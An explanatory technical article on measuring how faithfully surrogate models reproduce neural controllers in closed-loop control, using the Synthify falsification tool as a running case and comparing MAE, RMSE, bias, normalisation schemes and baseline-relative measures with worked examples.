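# Measuring how faithfully a surrogate reproduces a neural controller, and why mean absolute error alone can mislead

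## Neural controllers, their surrogates, and what fidelity means

A neural controller is a neural network that takes the state of a physical system as input and outputs a control signal, such as a steering angle for a car or a push for a balancing robot. Engineers usually train these networks by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many simulated runs to raise a numerical reward. These controllers can perform very well, but they take much longer to run than a simple formula and are hard to analyse. Researchers who want to test, explain or prove something about a controller therefore often work with a surrogate, a simpler or faster model built to give the same outputs. The surrogate may be a linear formula, a decision tree or a short program. Findings about the surrogate apply to the controller only to the extent that the two match. Fidelity usually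 means how closely the surrogate's outputs follow the controller's when both receive the same state.

### The closed loop

The plant is the physical system that the controller acts on, or a simulation of it. Sensors measure the plant's state, the controller computes a signal, actuators apply the signal, and the plant moves to a new state, which the controller reads in turn. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop, because each output helps to determine the next input. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, write one step of the loop as

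s′ = s + f(s, π(s)) × t

Here s is the current state, π(s) is the control signal for that state, f gives the rate at which the state changes under the plant's physics, and t is the length of the time step, during which the signal is constant. Their main example is an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless something keeps correcting it. Its state is an angle η and an angular velocity ω.

Replacing the controller with a surrogate changes only π in this equation. The effect can still grow, because a slightly different signal produces a slightly different next state, from which the surrogate computes its next signal. After a few hundred steps, the plant may be in a state it would never have reached with the original controller. Comparing the controller's and surrogate's outputs on a fixed list of states therefore measures something different from comparing their runs.

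### Why researchers replace the controller

The most obvious reason to use a surrogate is that a neural controller can be slow to run. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems through the Lens of Synthesized Proxy Programs*, timed 50 automated attempts to make a simulated self-driving car fail. Running the neural controller took 408.7 seconds, or 78.8% of the total, while simulating the car took 14.2% and the search algorithm 7.0%. A surrogate can also replace more than the controller. Sayom and Garcia (2025), in *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, reduced a drone's control logic and physics to the parts relevant to a given safety property, and reproduced a known flaw with a fraction of the computation needed for simulation.

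Formal verification, a more demanding use, aims to prove mathematically that no starting state in a given set ever leads to an unsafe one. Zhu and colleagues found the leading network verifiers ineffective for a neural controller that acts on a complex plant without a time limit. They instead fitted a linear program, which outputs −12.05η − 5.87ω, to the pendulum's controller. To prove the program safe, they looked for a "barrier" function of the state that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never increases from one step to the next. If such a function exists, the pendulum cannot fall with the program in control.

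Zhu and colleagues warn that the proof covers only the program and does not automatically extend to the network, which may behave in ways the program does not capture. They therefore run both. The network controls the plant, and the program takes over whenever the network's next action would move the plant outside the region that the proof covers. In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps, with tighter limits on the pendulum's swing, the pendulum entered the unsafe region 41 times under the network alone. The combined system prevented all of these violations, and the program overrode the network in only 414 of the five million decisions.

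Decision trees are another common choice for verification. Each branch of a typical tree compares one variable with a threshold, so the tree divides the set of possible states into boxes with a single action in each, and a verifier can apply the plant's equations to a whole box at once. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted trees to the controllers of small groups of simulated drones. The trees gave the network's action in 97.9% of held-out cases. Farooq and Iqbal used a model built from the trees to check properties such as the probability of a collision, then simulated the original networks and found that the two sets of figures agreed within 0.6 percentage points. They needed the simulations because 97.9% agreement does not guarantee that a result for the trees also holds for the networks.

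Researchers extracted trees from neural networks to explain them long before they applied the method to drones. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, which queries a trained network and builds a readable tree from its outputs. Another reason to use a surrogate is that a device with little processing power may be unable to run a large network in real time. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with 1,419 parameters to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, a standard test problem. A decision tree seven levels deep, with 330 parameters, achieved about the same reward or slightly more. When a surrogate permanently replaces the controller in this way, it can behave differently as long as it performs the task.

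### Fidelity, performance and failure

Researchers can test whether a surrogate gives the same outputs as the controller, whether it does the task well, and whether the whole system fails in the same situations with either one in the loop. Papers often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

The distinction between fidelity and performance comes from work on classifiers, networks that sort inputs into classes. In 1995 Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed four criteria for judging a set of rules extracted from a network: accuracy, fidelity, consistency (whether rules from different training sessions classify test cases alike) and comprehensibility. Dahlin and colleagues restate two of the criteria as probabilities:

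accuracy = P(ĉ(X) = C)

fidelity = P(ĉ(X) = nn(X))

X is a test case, ĉ(X) is the class the rules assign to it, nn(X) is the class the network assigns, and C is the correct class. The two formulas differ only in what they compare the rules with.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that fidelity and accuracy conflict wherever the network is wrong. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test cases correctly. Rules that copy it on every case have 100% fidelity but 90% accuracy, while rules that classify every case correctly have 100% accuracy but 90% fidelity. Zhou advises deciding what the rules are for. If they are to replace the network, accuracy matters and fidelity does not. If they are to show how the network works, fidelity matters, and rules that do better than the network are a bad sign because they hide its mistakes. A tester looking for a controller's faults therefore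 needs fidelity.

The argument needs some adjustment for controllers because, as Bewley (2020) notes in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, a controller has no list of correct actions to compare with. The closest equivalent to accuracy is performance. Reinforcement learning measures it by the return, which is the total reward over a run, often with later rewards counting for less. Two controllers can behave quite differently and earn the same return. High fidelity also does not guarantee good performance. In earlier experiments of his own that Bewley cites, the largest decision trees reproduced over 99.9% of a driving controller's actions on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes.

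He adds that, even for a fixed pair of models, fidelity depends on which states one averages over. These can be the states the controller visits, those the surrogate visits, or a selection that matters for a particular purpose, and the results will generally differ. A reported fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which states it covers.

Performance is a poor guide to whether the system fails in the same situations under the surrogate as under the original controller. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tested tree controllers on CartPole, a benchmark in which a moving cart balances a pole. They could not verify any of the tested controllers with near-maximal return as safe for 200 steps, and they could verify one of them for only 27. They trained these trees directly, without a network to imitate. Their method also overestimates the set of states the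 plant can reach, so a failed proof leaves open whether the pole falls, even when the controller's average return is nearly perfect.

A surrogate with high fidelity can still fail in different cases from the controller, because a crash may depend on the control signal in a handful of states out of thousands. A spurious failure occurs only with the surrogate in the loop, and a missed failure occurs only with the controller. Spurious failures waste a tester's time, but running the real controller exposes them. Missed failures are worse because nothing draws attention to them.

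### Specifications, robustness values and falsification

Counting failures requires an exact statement of what a failure is. A safety specification is a formal condition on the plant's states over time, and engineers commonly write it in signal temporal logic, a language for such conditions. For their self-driving car, Shi and colleagues use

□[0,200] (|η| < 90° ∧ |d| < 2.0)

The box means "always" and ∧ means "and". At every time step from 0 to 200, the car's heading must stay within 90° of the road's centreline, and the car's front must stay within 2.0 metres of that line.

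A run either satisfies this condition or violates it, but a search for failures works better with a number that shows how close the run came to failing, such as the robustness value. Shi and colleagues illustrate it with a variable a that must stay below 1.0. Suppose a is 0.5 at time 0 and 1.2 at time 1. The margins are 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2. The robustness value is the smaller of the two, −0.2, so the run violates the specification by 0.2. If the second reading were 0.9, the value would be 0.1 and the run would narrowly pass. When a specification combines several limits with "and", the robustness value is the smallest margin among them. A single bad step therefore determines the value for the entire run, whereas an average over the run would dilute it.

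Falsification is an automated search for starting conditions or inputs that push the robustness value below zero. Shi and colleagues use simulated annealing, which picks a random input, runs the system and computes the value. If the value is negative, the search has found a failure. Otherwise the algorithm changes the input slightly and runs the system again. It keeps the new input if the value went down; if the value went up by Δ, it keeps the input with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T normally falls as the search goes on. Accepting an occasional worse input helps the search escape local minima. If the search finds no failure, there may still be failures among the inputs it did not try. Each candidate requires a full run of the system, so falsification takes a long time when the controller is slow.

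### The running case: Synthify

Synthify is the tool that Shi and colleagues built to reduce this cost. It starts from a template in which each control signal is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, and it finds the weights by an evolution strategy, a method of optimisation by trial and error. In each round the algorithm makes 50 randomly altered copies of the current weights, runs the system and measures the distance between each copy's outputs and the controller's. It then updates the weights by

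θ ← θ + (α / mσ) Σ Nᵢ Rᵢ

where θ stands for the weights, α is the learning rate, m the number of copies, σ the size of the random changes, Nᵢ the change made in copy i, and Rᵢ that copy's standardised score, with a smaller distance counting as better. The weights drift towards the alterations that brought the outputs closer together. The rounds end when the distance falls below a threshold or after a maximum number of rounds. Nothing in the procedure rewards the program for driving well or for failing where the controller fails. Its target is fidelity alone.

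For the self-driving car the result fits on one line (with rounded coefficients):

steering = 0.207 × heading angle − 0.313 × distance − 0.272

Anyone can compute this program's output by hand. With the car exactly on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, it still outputs −0.272. With the car one metre to the positive side and the same heading, it outputs −0.585. The formula alone cannot show whether the neural controller also steers slightly to one side on a straight course. Determining that requires comparing the controller's outputs with the program's.

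Synthify then runs the falsification search with the program in the loop. It splits the specification into its separate limits (four for the car, since heading and distance each have an upper and a lower bound) and picks one to attack, usually at random but sometimes by choosing the one that earlier attempts came closest to breaking. When the search finds a violation, Synthify repeats the run with the real controller and reports a failure if the violation occurs there too. Otherwise the violation is spurious, and Synthify adjusts the program's weights by the same evolution strategy, starting from the input that produced the spurious violation and using a much smaller learning rate to avoid overfitting to that case. Checking violations on the real system is standard practice for surrogates, and *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*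 (2026) also requires it for a surrogate of the whole system. The check guards only against false alarms. If the controller would fail on an input where the program does not, nothing prompts Synthify to run the controller on it.

Averaged over eight systems, 50 attempts took 97.0 seconds with Synthify, compared with 781.3 seconds when Shi and colleagues switched off the program and ran the neural controller throughout. The eight systems and their controllers come from work by Zhu and colleagues.

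| System | State variables in / control signals out | Steps | What the specification limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 / 1 | 200 | pole angle, cart position, two velocities |
| Pendulum | 2 / 1 | 200 | angle and angular velocity |
| Quadcopter | 2 / 1 | 300 | pitch and yaw angles |
| Self-Driving | 2 / 1 | 200 | heading angle and distance from the centreline |
| Lane Keeping | 4 / 2 | 300 | one distance, within 0.9 m |
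| 4-Car Platoon | 7 / 4 | 200 | seven variables for the spacing of the cars |
| 8-Car Platoon | 15 / 8 | 200 | fifteen variables for the spacing of the cars |
| Oscillator | 18 / 2 | 300 | output of a filter, below 0.05 |

Shi and colleagues used eight of the 15 systems that Zhu and colleagues had published. They left out the other seven because their controllers had never violated a specification in the earlier experiments, so the table includes only systems where one could expect a search to find a violation. For each system, they report the mean absolute error between the program's outputs and the controller's on a common scale (0.19 on average) and the number of spurious failures the search ran into (2.1 on average).

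## How mean absolute error is computed and what it averages away

Synthify's average error of 0.19 covers eight control systems, ten repetitions of the experiment and 1,000 time steps per run. Shi and colleagues condense all these comparisons into one number with the mean absolute error (MAE). Each comparison starts by subtracting the controller's output from the surrogate's, which gives an error dᵢ. For N comparisons,

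MAE = (1/N) Σ |dᵢ|

The vertical bars remove the minus sign from a negative error, and Σ adds up the results. Three other common summaries use the same errors:

root mean square error (RMSE) = √((1/N) Σ dᵢ²)

bias, or signed mean error = (1/N) Σ dᵢ

maximum error = the largest |dᵢ|

If the errors are 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the MAE is 0.20, the RMSE 0.26, the bias 0.15 and the maximum error 0.5.

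MAE, RMSE and maximum error all ignore sign, so none of them shows whether the surrogate steers too far left or too far right. Bias does, but positive and negative errors cancel, so a surrogate that is badly wrong in both directions can have a bias of zero. RMSE gives large errors more weight than MAE does. EUMeTrain's *Mean Absolute Error (MAE) and Root Mean Squared Error (RMSE)*, a training page for weather forecasters, calls MAE a linear score. One error of 1.0 adds as much to the MAE total as twenty errors of 0.05, but as much to the sum of squares behind RMSE as four hundred of them. Maximum error ignores everything except the largest error. When computed from a sample, it gives only the worst error among the sampled states, although *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes it as the worst error a model can make.

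When a controller has several outputs, averaging can also hide which one is wrong. In the Python library scikit-learn, the function *sklearn.metrics.mean_absolute_error* averages over all outputs by default, but its "raw_values" setting returns a separate error for each. Synthify's 4-Car Platoon has four control signals, and Shi and colleagues report a single MAE of 0.11 for it. If they weighted the signals equally, the surrogate could have an MAE of 0.11 on every signal, or zero on three and 0.44 on the fourth. The difference matters to a tester, particularly if the fourth signal controls the car most likely to crash.

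### Three surrogates with the same MAE

A plant with a single state variable x is enough to show how much MAE can hide. At each step,

next x = 1.1x + u

Without control, x grows by 10% per step. The controller outputs u = −0.6x, which turns the equation into next x = 0.5x, so x halves at every step. Suppose the safety specification requires x to stay within 0.5 of zero. With the controller in the loop, a run that starts at x = 0 stays there and is safe.

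If a surrogate that outputs −0.6x plus an error e replaces the controller, the closed loop becomes next x = 0.5x + e. The MAE is 0.05 for a constant error of 0.05, for an error that alternates between +0.05 and −0.05, and for a spike of 1.0 once every 20 steps with no error in between (1.0/20 = 0.05).

With the constant error, x rises from 0 to 0.05, 0.075, 0.0875 and on towards 0.10, where it levels off because halving 0.10 and adding 0.05 gives 0.10 again. With the alternating error, each error partly cancels the previous one, and x settles into alternating between +0.033 and −0.033. The spike raises x straight to 1.0. It then halves to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and is practically zero when the next spike arrives.

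| Error added to u | MAE | RMSE | Bias | Maximum error | Largest settled deviation of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Alternating ±0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.033 |
| Spike of 1.0 every 20 steps | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the spiking surrogate exceeds the limit of 0.5. Its RMSE is more than four times that of either other surrogate, but RMSE is the same for the constant and alternating errors, even though the constant error pushes the plant three times as far. Bias differs between those two but is the same for the constant error and the spikes. RMSE and bias work well together because the squared RMSE equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors around it. This sum is 0.0025 + 0 for the constant error, 0 + 0.0025 for the alternating error, and 0.0025 + 0.0475 for the spikes. MAE has no such simple split, which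 is one reason statisticians have long preferred squares, though Robeson and Willmott have since proposed a way to split MAE in *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components*.

Averaging the plant's state instead of the control signal has the same problem. Over 20 steps, the deviations after a spike add up to about 2, so x is on average 0.10 from zero. The constant error gives the same average but never breaks the limit.

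With the spiking surrogate, the violation of the limit is a spurious failure, since the real controller never leaves zero. But the order of subtraction doesn't affect |dᵢ|. If the controller has the spikes and the surrogate is the smooth formula −0.6x, the MAE is still 0.05, and the same violation becomes a missed failure. Of the measures in the table, only bias changes when the two are swapped, and only in sign.

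All four measures also ignore the order of the errors. Suppose the alternating surrogate keeps its error at +0.05 for 100 steps and then at −0.05 for 100 steps, instead of switching every step. The four measures stay the same, but x now has time to reach 0.10. Bunching the spikes has a larger effect on x. Three spikes in a row every 60 steps give the same MAE, RMSE, bias and maximum error as one every 20, but they drive x to 1.0, 1.5 and then 1.75. A plot of the errors over time would show the difference, as would the correlation between each error and the next.

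### Same states or separate runs

The table assumes that the surrogate and controller receive the same x at each comparison. One can arrange this by recording a list of states and giving each one to both models. One can instead start both models from the same state, let each control its own copy of the plant, and subtract their outputs at each step. This second method mixes the surrogate's errors with their effects on the plant, and its MAE can be higher or lower than the first method's.

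In the example, comparing separate runs lowers the MAE for the constant error from 0.05 to 0.01. The controller stays at x = 0 and outputs 0, while the surrogate's run settles at x = 0.10, where it outputs −0.6 × 0.10 + 0.05 = −0.01. The step-by-step difference between the settled runs is small because the surrogate is by then correcting for most of its own error. The same calculation gives 0.07 for the alternating error and 0.11 for the spikes. Separate runs distinguish the three surrogates, but the one with the constant error has the lowest MAE even though it displaces the plant three times as far as the one with the alternating error.

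Both runs must also start from the same state. If two identical copies of the controller start at x = 1 and x = 0.5, their first outputs are −0.6 and −0.3, which would count as an error of 0.3 despite there being no difference between the controllers.

Small delays cause a similar problem. Suppose that in a ten-step run the controller makes a single correction of 1.0 at step 5, and the surrogate, in its own run, makes the same correction at step 6. Their outputs differ by 1.0 at both steps, so the MAE is 0.2. A surrogate that never makes the correction is wrong only at step 5, so its MAE is 0.1, lower than that of the surrogate that acts one step late.

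The same difficulty arises when comparing two models of a physical system. *Computing the Skorokhod Distance between Polygonal Traces* (2014) points out that a run can be far from a copy of itself with an arbitrarily small shift in time. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (2015) therefore proposes a distance that allows for timing. It stretches or compresses the time axis of one run to line it up with the other, and accounts for both how much the axis changed and how far apart the values remain. For the late correction above, the shift would be one step and the remaining difference in value would be zero. Whether such a shift is harmless depends on the plant, since a car that brakes one step late may crash.

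Forecasters of time series also measure timing separately. *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models* (2019) scores each forecast on squared error, shape and timing. Networks trained on squared error alone smoothed out sudden drops and spikes. Those trained on a loss that combined shape and timing did better on shape in all six experiments, and their squared error was about the same in three. A low error can also hide a delay when the signal changes slowly. If the output rises by 0.01 per step, a prediction that is one step late is off by only 0.01. *Addressing Prediction Delays in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) warns that a good squared-error score does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

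In research on self-driving cars, a different pairing often comes with a different measure. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks that steer a car from camera images. In offline testing, they gave each network a fixed sequence of images and used MAE and RMSE to average its error against the steering angle recorded for each image. In online testing, the network drove a simulated car, so each steering angle affected the next image. Here they used a maximum instead of an average, measuring the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane and counting 1.5 metres or more as a safety violation.

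Shi and colleagues do not state whether they compared Synthify's programs with the controllers in the same states or ran them separately. They write that both "run for 1000 time steps", and their formula subtracts the two outputs at each time step, which would fit either method. When they describe how Synthify fits the program, they mention collecting states from the system for the comparison. This suggests shared states, but it concerns the fitting and not the later measurement. If the program and controller shared their states, the 0.19 describes how well the program copies the controller in those states. If they ran separately, it also includes the effects of feedback and timing, and part of it may come from runs that drifted apart after a small early error.

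### MAE or root mean square error

Shi and colleagues report MAE but not RMSE, and they justify MAE as a common measure for models with continuous outputs. *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* (Hodson, 2022) traces the dispute over absolute and squared errors back to the eighteenth century. In 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that squared errors are better when errors follow a normal distribution. He let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute errors often work better in practice, because real observations include outliers.

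The modern argument over MAE and RMSE began among climate researchers. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, objected that RMSE mixes the average size of the errors with how much their sizes vary and with the number of errors. In their made-up sets of four errors, all with an MAE of 2.0, the RMSE ranged from 2.0, when every error had size 2, to 4.0, when three were zero and one was 8. Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura wrote in Eos in 2017 that RMSE always lies between the MAE and √n times the MAE, where n is the number of errors. It reaches the upper limit when only one error is nonzero. They concluded that RMSE erratically overstates the typical error and that scientists should stop reporting it as an average.

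This sensitivity to a few large errors is useful when testing a controller. Synthify's surrogate for the self-driving car has an MAE of 0.07, on a scale where no error can exceed 1. Over 1,000 steps, this could mean an error of 0.07 at every step, or the largest possible error at 70 steps and none at the other 930. The RMSE would be 0.07 in the first case and 0.26 in the second, so reporting RMSE would have narrowed the possibilities.

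Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, replied that Willmott and Matsuura had shown only that the two measures differ. They pointed out that it is just as easy to construct sets of errors with the same RMSE and different MAEs, and that any single number captures only one aspect of the errors. Willmott and colleagues had also argued that measures based on squares violate the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. Chai and Draxler showed that this is true of the mean of the squares but not of its square root. RMSE therefore obeys the rule, as does MAE, which is useful when one surrogate imitates another. If a tree has an RMSE of 0.1 against a network, and a smaller tree has an RMSE of 0.1 against the first tree on the same states, the smaller tree's RMSE against the network is at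 most 0.2.

Chai and Draxler prefer RMSE when errors follow a normal distribution, because a normal distribution with a mean of zero is fully determined by its RMSE. They generated random errors with a true standard deviation of 1. With 100 errors per set, the RMSE came within 5% of that value. With four, it ranged from 0.65 to 1.48. In the large samples, the MAE settled at 0.80, so normally distributed errors have an RMSE about 1.25 times their MAE. For the spiking surrogate, the ratio is about 4.5, a sign that a few large errors dominate the RMSE. In the final version of their article, Chai and Draxler say they do not consider RMSE superior to MAE and that judging a model often takes several measures.

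A case from chemistry shows that this can change which surrogate one would choose. *Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking* (2020) compares two faster substitutes for a slow calculation of molecular energies, a machine-learning model and a conventional approximation. The learned model had a slightly lower MAE, 1.26 kcal/mol against 1.31, but its root mean square deviation, a close relative of RMSE, was 2.44 against about 1.7 because it occasionally made much larger mistakes. The article recommends the conventional method and suggests also reporting Q95, the size that 95% of the errors do not exceed. Q95 would not necessarily help a tester, however. If the spikes in the example came once every 21 steps instead of every 20, more than 95% of the errors would be zero, so Q95 would be zero too, though the plant would still leave its safe range every time.

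Hodson argues that the choice between RMSE and MAE depends on how the errors are distributed. He looks for the model that makes the observed data most probable. If errors follow a normal distribution, the logarithm of that probability contains the term −Σdᵢ²/(2σ²), where σ is the distribution's standard deviation, and that model is the one with the smallest RMSE. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the term is −Σ|dᵢ|/b, where b sets the width, and that model is the one with the smallest MAE. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) gives the same derivation for training neural networks.

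Hodson's criterion works less well for surrogates. Applied to the spiking surrogate's errors, it favours MAE: with the best-fitting width for each distribution, the average log-likelihood per step is about 1.30 for the Laplace and 0.08 for the normal. But MAE makes this surrogate look the same as the two safe ones. The criterion is meant for finding the most plausible model from imperfect data, where a few large errors may be noise. A surrogate's errors are differences between two computed outputs, so a large error is a real disagreement.

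Fitting a surrogate to minimise MAE can remove the behaviour a tester is looking for. Suppose a surrogate cannot distinguish 20 states and must give the same output in all of them, while the controller outputs 0 in 19 of them and a strong push of 1.0 in the last. The output with the smallest MAE is 0, so the surrogate never makes the push. Minimising squared error gives 0.05. Shi and colleagues do not specify whether the distance that Synthify minimises uses absolute or squared errors, but neither would reproduce the push in a case like this.

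Hodson also notes that both derivations assume independent errors. Errors in a control loop are usually not independent, because one state leads to the next and a surrogate that is wrong in one state is often wrong in neighbouring states. For errors that fit neither distribution, one of his suggestions is to describe them in parts. Hydrologists do this for rainfall, with one component for whether it rains and another for how much falls when it does. Similarly, the spiking surrogate could be described as wrong in 5% of steps, by 1.0 each time.

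## Putting the outputs of different systems on one scale

An MAE has the same unit as the outputs it compares. An error of 0.5 is small for a steering signal that runs from −10 to 10 but large for a force that never exceeds 1, and the average of the two errors has no meaningful unit. Synthify's controllers steer cars, balance poles and space out platoons, so Shi and colleagues had to put the outputs on a common scale before averaging the errors.

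Averages of raw errors also depend on arbitrary choices of unit. In *Baseline Results for Selected Nonlinear System Identification Benchmarks*, Champneys, Beintema and colleagues (2024) tested ten standard methods of system identification, which fits models of physical systems to recorded inputs and outputs. On a benchmark measured in millivolts, a linear model had an RMSE of 43.4 and a type of recurrent neural network had 3.97. On another, measured in millimetres, the linear model had 5.53 and the network 220. The averages are 24.5 for the linear model and 112 for the network, so the linear model seems better. If the second benchmark were measured in metres, the averages would be 21.7 and 2.1, and the network would seem far better. Champneys and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving each error in its own unit.

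Sharing a unit is not enough if some series are much larger than others. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) cites a re-examination of a forecasting contest with 1,001 series. Five series dominated the ranking by RMSE, and the other 996 had little influence on it.

Differences in scale also matter when fitting a surrogate. For all eight systems, Shi and colleagues stop adjusting a program once its distance from the controller falls below 0.1. They do not state whether the distance is in raw units. If it is an average error in raw units, 0.1 is half a percent of the car's permitted steering range, while a program that always outputs zero could meet the threshold for a controller whose output stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

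### Dividing by a range

A simple remedy is to map every output y onto a scale where some value a becomes 0 and some value b becomes 1:

y′ = (y − a) / (b − a)

If we normalise each output y of the surrogate and the controller as (y − a)/(b − a), using the same a and b for both, a cancels in their difference and the normalised MAE is the raw MAE divided by b − a. It has no unit, but its meaning depends on how a and b are chosen.

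The range used to normalise MAE can be taken from the smallest and largest outputs on record, which requires no knowledge of the hardware but lets two extreme outputs set the scale for all the others. Suppose a controller's outputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 over 1,000 steps, and a surrogate has an MAE of 0.2. The normalised MAE is 0.2/2 = 0.10. If the controller outputs 10 at just one step, the range grows to 11 and the normalised MAE drops to 0.018, provided the raw MAE stays the same. Extending a recording can widen the range but never narrow it, so an unchanged surrogate tends to look better the longer the recording. If a controller's output barely changes, the range is close to zero, and dividing by it turns tiny errors into huge ones.

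The divisor can also come from the surrogate. Dahlin and colleagues compared their trees with the original network by estimating the return each would earn from many starting states. They divided the RMS difference between the two sets of estimates by the largest absolute value in the tree's set. This kind of divisor understates the error of surrogates that exaggerate. If a controller outputs ±1 and a surrogate outputs ±10 with the same signs, the error is always 9. Dividing by the controller's maximum gives 9, but dividing by the surrogate's gives 0.9, and that result would stay below 1 however much the surrogate exaggerated. In the test with the underpowered car, the normalised error of ordinary decision trees rose slightly with depth, although deeper trees chose the network's action in more states. Since each tree had its own divisor, the rise may reflect larger errors or just smaller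 maxima.

Actuator limits are the same for every run and every surrogate. In Synthify's self-driving system, a regulator keeps the steering signal between −10 and 10, which gives a divisor of 20. But a controller may use only a small part of its permitted range. If the steering stays between −1 and 1, a surrogate that always outputs 0 has a normalised MAE of at most 0.05, even though it never steers. The error also depends on whether outputs are compared before or after the regulator. If the controller outputs 10 and the surrogate 15, the error is 5 before the regulator and 0 after it.

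### Dividing by the spread

A divisor based on how much the controller's outputs typically vary depends less on the extremes. The usual choices are the standard deviation, σ, and the interquartile range (IQR), which is the width of the middle half of the outputs. The normalised errors are MAE/σ and MAE/IQR. For the controller with outputs between −1 and 1, the single output of 10 affects the four divisors very differently:

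| Divisor | Normalised MAE without the extreme output | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed range | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| Actuator limits of −10 and 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Interquartile range | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The standard deviation still changes because it squares the outputs, and the one extreme output adds 100 to a sum of squares that is about 333 for the other 999 steps. The IQR hardly changes, but it fails for a controller that is usually at rest. If the output is exactly 0 at 90% of steps, the middle half of the outputs is all zeros, so the IQR is 0 and the MAE can't be divided by it. Dividing the MAE by the standard deviation or the IQR doesn't give a percentage, since the MAE can be several times either one.

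Dividing each error by the controller's output at that step gives a percentage error. Armstrong and Collopy point out that this only makes sense for quantities with a meaningful zero. A steering signal has one, but it often passes through zero. An error of 0.05 is 5% of an output of 1, 500% of an output of 0.01, and infinite as a percentage of zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, found the same problem in ordinary business data. Several widely recommended measures came out infinite or undefined on their examples, which included monthly stock returns and sales of a lubricant, both containing exact zeros.

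### Comparing with a simple baseline

An error is easier to judge when compared with that of a much simpler model. Champneys and colleagues consider it imperative to report such baselines, and their results for the benchmark in millimetres show why. One neural network had an RMSE of 74.1, which is hard to interpret on its own but is poor compared with the linear model's 5.53. Of the eight nonlinear models they tried on this benchmark, only one did better than the linear model, and the other seven had errors at least 13 times the linear model's.

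Some measures include the baseline in the formula. With y for the controller's output, ŷ for the surrogate's and ȳ for the controller's average output, the common ones are

relative absolute error = Σ|y − ŷ| / Σ|y − ȳ|

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

fit percentage = 100 × (1 − √(Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²))

Relative absolute error, R² and fit percentage all compare the surrogate with the constant prediction ȳ. This constant has a relative absolute error of 1, an R² of 0 and a fit of 0%. A perfect surrogate has a relative absolute error of 0, an R² of 1 and a fit of 100%. R² and the fit percentage are negative if the surrogate does worse than the constant.

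R² and the fit percentage use the same ratio, but R² usually gives the higher score. In *Chameleon*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) trained neural networks to replace parts of a robotic vehicle's conventional control software after a cyberattack, and they report an average R² of 0.96. For a single surrogate, an R² of 0.96 means a squared-error ratio of 0.04. The square root of that is 0.2, so the fit is only 80%. Singh (2019), answering a MATLAB user in *System Identification fitness criterion (NRMSE vs NMSE)*, also explains that the squared ratio is more forgiving when the ratio is below 1.

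The direction of the scale can also cause confusion. According to its documentation, MATLAB's *goodnessOfFit* function once returned 1 minus the error ratio and now returns the ratio itself, so 0.8 from the old version corresponds to 0.2 from the new one.

R² also depends on how varied the recorded states are. A surrogate with an RMSE of 0.1 has an R² of 0.75 if the controller's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.99 if they have a standard deviation of 1. A tester can therefore raise R² by adding states that call for strong corrections, even if the surrogate's errors stay the same size. If the controller's output is nearly constant, small errors can make R² strongly negative.

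R² can also mean the square of the correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of outputs follow a straight line when plotted against each other. This version is unaffected by errors of scale and offset, so a surrogate that outputs half the controller's signal has a squared correlation of 1. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) calls R² a correlation score and uses it to compare a neural controller's torque commands with a decision tree's actions. It pairs R² with the mean squared error, which increases when the scale or offset is wrong.

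Hyndman and Koehler chose a different baseline for their mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It is a "naive" forecast that each value will equal the previous one. As RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R, gives the formula, each error eₜ becomes

qₜ = eₜ / ((1/(n − 1)) Σ|Yᵢ − Yᵢ₋₁|)

The MASE is the average absolute value of qₜ. The values Yᵢ come from the data used to fit the model, n is their number, and the sum runs from the second value to the last. A MASE of 2 means that the errors are on average twice as large as the naive forecast's errors on the fitting data. Among the measures Hyndman and Koehler compared, only the MASE worked on all three of their example series, because it divides by zero only if the fitting data never change. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, supports their recommendation because the MASE suits the standard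 statistical tests of whether two forecasts are equally accurate.

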